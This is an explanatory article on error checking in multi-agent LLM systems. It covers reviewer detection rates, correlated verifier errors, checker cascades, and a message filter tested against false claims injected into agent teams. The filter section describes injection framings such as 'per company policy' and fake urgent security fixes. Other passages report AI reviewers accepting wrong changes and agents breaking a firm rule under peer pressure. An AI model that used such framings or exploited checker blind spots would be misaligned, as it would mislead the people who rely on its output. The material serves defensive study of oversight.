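The last row shows how sensitive the gain is to false alarms. Correct results are 19 times as common as errors here, so if the checker spoiled more than about 4% of the correct ones, the chain would fail less often without it. Bu and colleagues' inspector that couldn't see the original problem had this effect on two of the four models when there was no error to find.

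A developer can reduce this risk by making the stage redo rejected work instead of letting the checker rewrite it. Suppose a check catches 80% of errors, never rejects correct work, and the stage tries again until it passes. Checking every stage gives 90% success and takes about 10.4 stage runs and 10.4 checks on average. Checking only the finished result, and rerunning the whole chain after each rejection, gives 88% success and takes about 14.7 stage runs and 1.5 checks. If a check costs as much as a stage run, checking only the finished result is cheaper.

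That comparison assumes that an error is as easy to find in the finished result as in one stage's output, which is doubtful. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, had AI reviewers look for known bugs in code changes. The odds of finding the bug fell by 41% for each standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the change's size. A final check also comes too late if an earlier stage has already sent a payment or deleted a file.

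### How many errors do model checkers miss?

Trust My Bot makes a tool that has a second model review every batch of code before developers share it. Two of its researchers and a colleague tested how well such reviews work in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026). Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard.

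The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. At high effort, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong changes, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%. At low effort, those rates rose to 67%, 65% and 78%. Across all settings, the reviewers rejected a correct change in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. A review cost about nine cents on average with Opus and half a cent with Haiku.

These figures probably overstate how many errors such a reviewer would miss in ordinary use, because the usual tests had already screened out the obvious ones. Also, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test checked something the task may not have required.

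Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University found a higher detection rate for past bugs in 98 open-source projects. Claude Opus 5 identified the known bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on Microsoft's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. The benchmark measures missed bugs but not false alarms. Its bugs also date back as far as 2015, so many come from human programmers rather than models like the reviewer.

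If a chain could repair every error its checker caught, a 55% detection rate would raise the ten-stage success rate from 60% to 80%, and a 72% rate would raise it to 87%. Real gains would be smaller, since agents often replace one wrong answer with another.

A checker can also miss a larger share of errors as the agents it checks improve. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had gpt-4o-mini judge answers to school word problems by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model but 55% of those from a model with 14 billion parameters, which made fewer mistakes.

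A stronger checker missed far fewer errors. On hard math problems answered by a 7-billion-parameter model, gpt-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while gpt-4.1 accepted about 5%. But gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. At those rates, a ten-stage chain that redid all rejected work would succeed about 97% of the time and need 12.3 stage runs instead of 10. If the false alarms were random, they would mainly cost money. If the checker rejected the same correct answer every time, the chain would be stuck at that stage.

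To measure these failures, developers need a sample of results graded by people or by a program with the right answers, not by the checker itself. In one of Rajput and colleagues' systems, the checker's verdicts implied that about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong. Grading against the answer key showed that between 14% and 32% were wrong, depending on how often the researchers had retrained the answering model.

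### Is a second opinion better from a different model?

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), open-weight models checked one another's answers on nine benchmarks. Checking helped most when the two models came from different families and least when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from another family.

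For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that, according to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so its advantage may come from having a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews and excluded one run of doubtful origin.

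Models from different families still share many errors, as Kohli's panel showed, but mixing families seems to help somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data and found that the correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

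More encouragingly, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the work of research and coding agents, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% to 21% on average. This doesn't prove that their errors are independent. If overlap means shared errors as a share of all errors, two unrelated checkers that are each wrong 30% of the time would have an overlap of about 18%.

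Shared errors matter even more when a developer stacks several checks. Suppose each check in the ten-stage chain misses 20% of errors. Adding a second check after each stage raises the chain's success rate from 90% to 98% if the two checks' misses are independent, because the second catches most of what the first missed, but the rate stays at 90% if both miss the same errors.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the cases in between. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of fooling a check. If a share *p* of answers is right to begin with, and checks never reject a right answer, the share that is right after *k* checks is

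*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*ₖ),

where *m*ₖ is the average of αᵏ over all wrong answers. With *p* = 0.5 and an average α of 0.3, independent checks would raise the share of right answers to 99.8% after five checks. With a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer, it reaches only 95.3%. The wrong answers that pass the first few checks are mostly the convincing ones, so later checks face a harder selection.

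If some errors pass every check of a given kind, adding more of those checks can't raise accuracy above a certain limit. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Real checks also reject some right answers. In Han's model, this can make accuracy peak after a few checks and then fall, because later checks remove right answers faster than the remaining wrong ones.

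Han concludes that developers should add different kinds of checks rather than more of the same kind. A program that runs the code or looks up a number in the source file doesn't depend on what sounds plausible to a language model. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), official test results let a weak reviewer separate real defects in a stronger agent's code from false alarms. Without such evidence, larger reviewers were not consistently better. The paper treats the official results as an upper bound because developers rarely have a complete set of tests.

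Changing the prompt can also improve results more cheaply than adding agents. When Yang and colleagues told a reviewer to explore the code more thoroughly, bug detection improved by up to 5.8% and the cost rose by 10%. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

### Filtering claims and protecting the hub

Xie and colleagues built a filter that checks every message between agents before delivery. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through, and claims that contradict it go back to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. The filter has three modes for the remaining claims, which are uncertain. In fast mode, it forwards them with a warning. In balanced mode, it verifies those from hubs and other agents that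 combine information or make decisions, and in strict mode it verifies them all.

The researchers tried to get a false claim into the final result of three systems: a chain (MetaGPT), a fully connected group (AutoGen) and a star (LangGraph). They compared the filter with agents that reviewed their own messages, AGrail (which judges whole messages) and a guard that controls which agent may act next.

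| Protection | Runs with a usable result free of the false claim | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Filter, fast mode | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced mode | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Filter, strict mode | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| AGrail | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Control of who acts next | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

In a related test, runs without any protection used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds, but only 2% of them ended without the false claim. AGrail kept the false claim out of 79% of final results, but it usually stopped the team from finishing.

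Strict mode used almost twice as many tokens as balanced mode for two more percentage points, so checking the influential agents first seems to be an efficient choice. In the star, for example, when the false claim came with a phrase such as "per company policy", fast mode produced a good result in 58% of LangGraph runs and balanced mode in 86%. Verifying more claims from hubs brought no such gain in the fully connected group, which has no hub. In the star, however, balanced mode used about as many tokens as strict mode, probably because most messages there pass through the hub. It also did no better than fast mode when the attackers presented the false claim as an urgent security fix.

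A warning by itself had almost no effect. When Xie and colleagues had the filter flag false claims without blocking them, only 3% of final results were free of them, even though these runs used 35,000 tokens. The filter's success also depended on a knowledge base the researchers built themselves. A company whose records don't cover the disputed claim would have to leave it marked as uncertain.

Merge points need a different safeguard, because a filter for false claims won't catch a missing one. After every merge, a developer could search the document for the exact identifiers that must survive, as Mazumder and colleagues did to score their runs, and send it back if one is missing. This check would cost almost nothing to run, but it won't detect whether the agent also wrote something that contradicts the constraint.

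### Can a search find a safer topology?

An automatic search for topologies that resist errors did no better than random selection when Bu and colleagues tried it with 30 topologies on competition mathematics. One search looked for topologies that were accurate and kept their accuracy after an injected error, while another looked only for accuracy. On topologies held back from the search, those chosen for robustness kept 98.5% of their accuracy, compared with 99.0% for those chosen for accuracy alone and 99.1% for those chosen at random.

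The differences are too small to rank the three methods or to justify the more elaborate search. A detailed model of how errors spread through the graph also predicted the damage no better than a simple rule based on how close an agent is to the final output.

The test covered only one model, and most of its topologies performed similarly, so a search for a better one had little room for improvement. In four of the 30 topologies, the injected error could not reach any later agent. The researchers also did not test these topologies with the false intermediate value that was so harmful in their pipelines. A developer can still remove links between agents to save tokens, as in the sparse debates described earlier.

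Topology may be more useful for working out what went wrong. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* links 851 records of agent runs to the types of failure that Cemri and colleagues defined. In layered pipelines, agents were more likely to withhold information or ignore what they received. Centralized systems had more trouble checking results, and agents that shared a message pool departed from the specification more often.

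A judge model scored higher when researchers gave it the topology of each run, how often each failure occurs in that topology, and a short description of the typical problems. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each type of failure equal weight, the score rose from 0.17 to 0.35 for a small model and from 0.37 to 0.40 for GPT-5.4. With the extra information, the small model did almost as well as GPT-5.4 did without it, and would cost about 6% as much as GPT-5.4 for 1,000 runs of the same system.

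Each framework in these records has only one topology, so the judge's improvement may reflect patterns specific to ChatDev or MetaGPT rather than the effect of topology. On deliberately broken runs from other systems, the small model's score rose only from 0.30 to 0.32. The method also identifies the type of failure but not the agent or step that caused it. It can suggest whether to look first at the handoffs or at the hub's final check, but a developer still has to find the message where the failure occurred.

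### When average accuracy is the wrong guide

A design with a higher success rate can be the worse choice if its rare failures do lasting harm. Suppose one version of the bus system succeeds in 95% of runs, but in 1% of runs the council orders buses that the depot can't charge. A more cautious version succeeds in 88% of runs and places a wrong order in 0.1%. If a wrong order costs €1 million and rerunning the system after any other failure costs €10, failures cost an average of about €10,000 per run with the first version and about €1,000 with the second.

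Accuracy tests are also too small to reveal such failures. A developer who sees no wrong order in 100 runs can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 runs with no wrong orders.

Some of these failures don't show up in task scores. Mazumder and colleagues gave an agent a firm rule and had its teammates treat breaking it as normal. Llama 3.1 8B broke the rule in 10.1% of its responses and Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B in 0.9%, but the teams still produced complete and relevant work.

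For steps that nobody can undo, making the harmful action impossible is therefore safer than relying on a low average error rate. In the bus project, a program could read the charging limit directly from the source file and refuse any order that exceeds it, regardless of what the six agents have agreed. Where no program can test the condition, such as whether a contract is fair, a person can approve the step. This will sometimes delay a correct order, but the delay is worth accepting when a wrong order would do much more harm.
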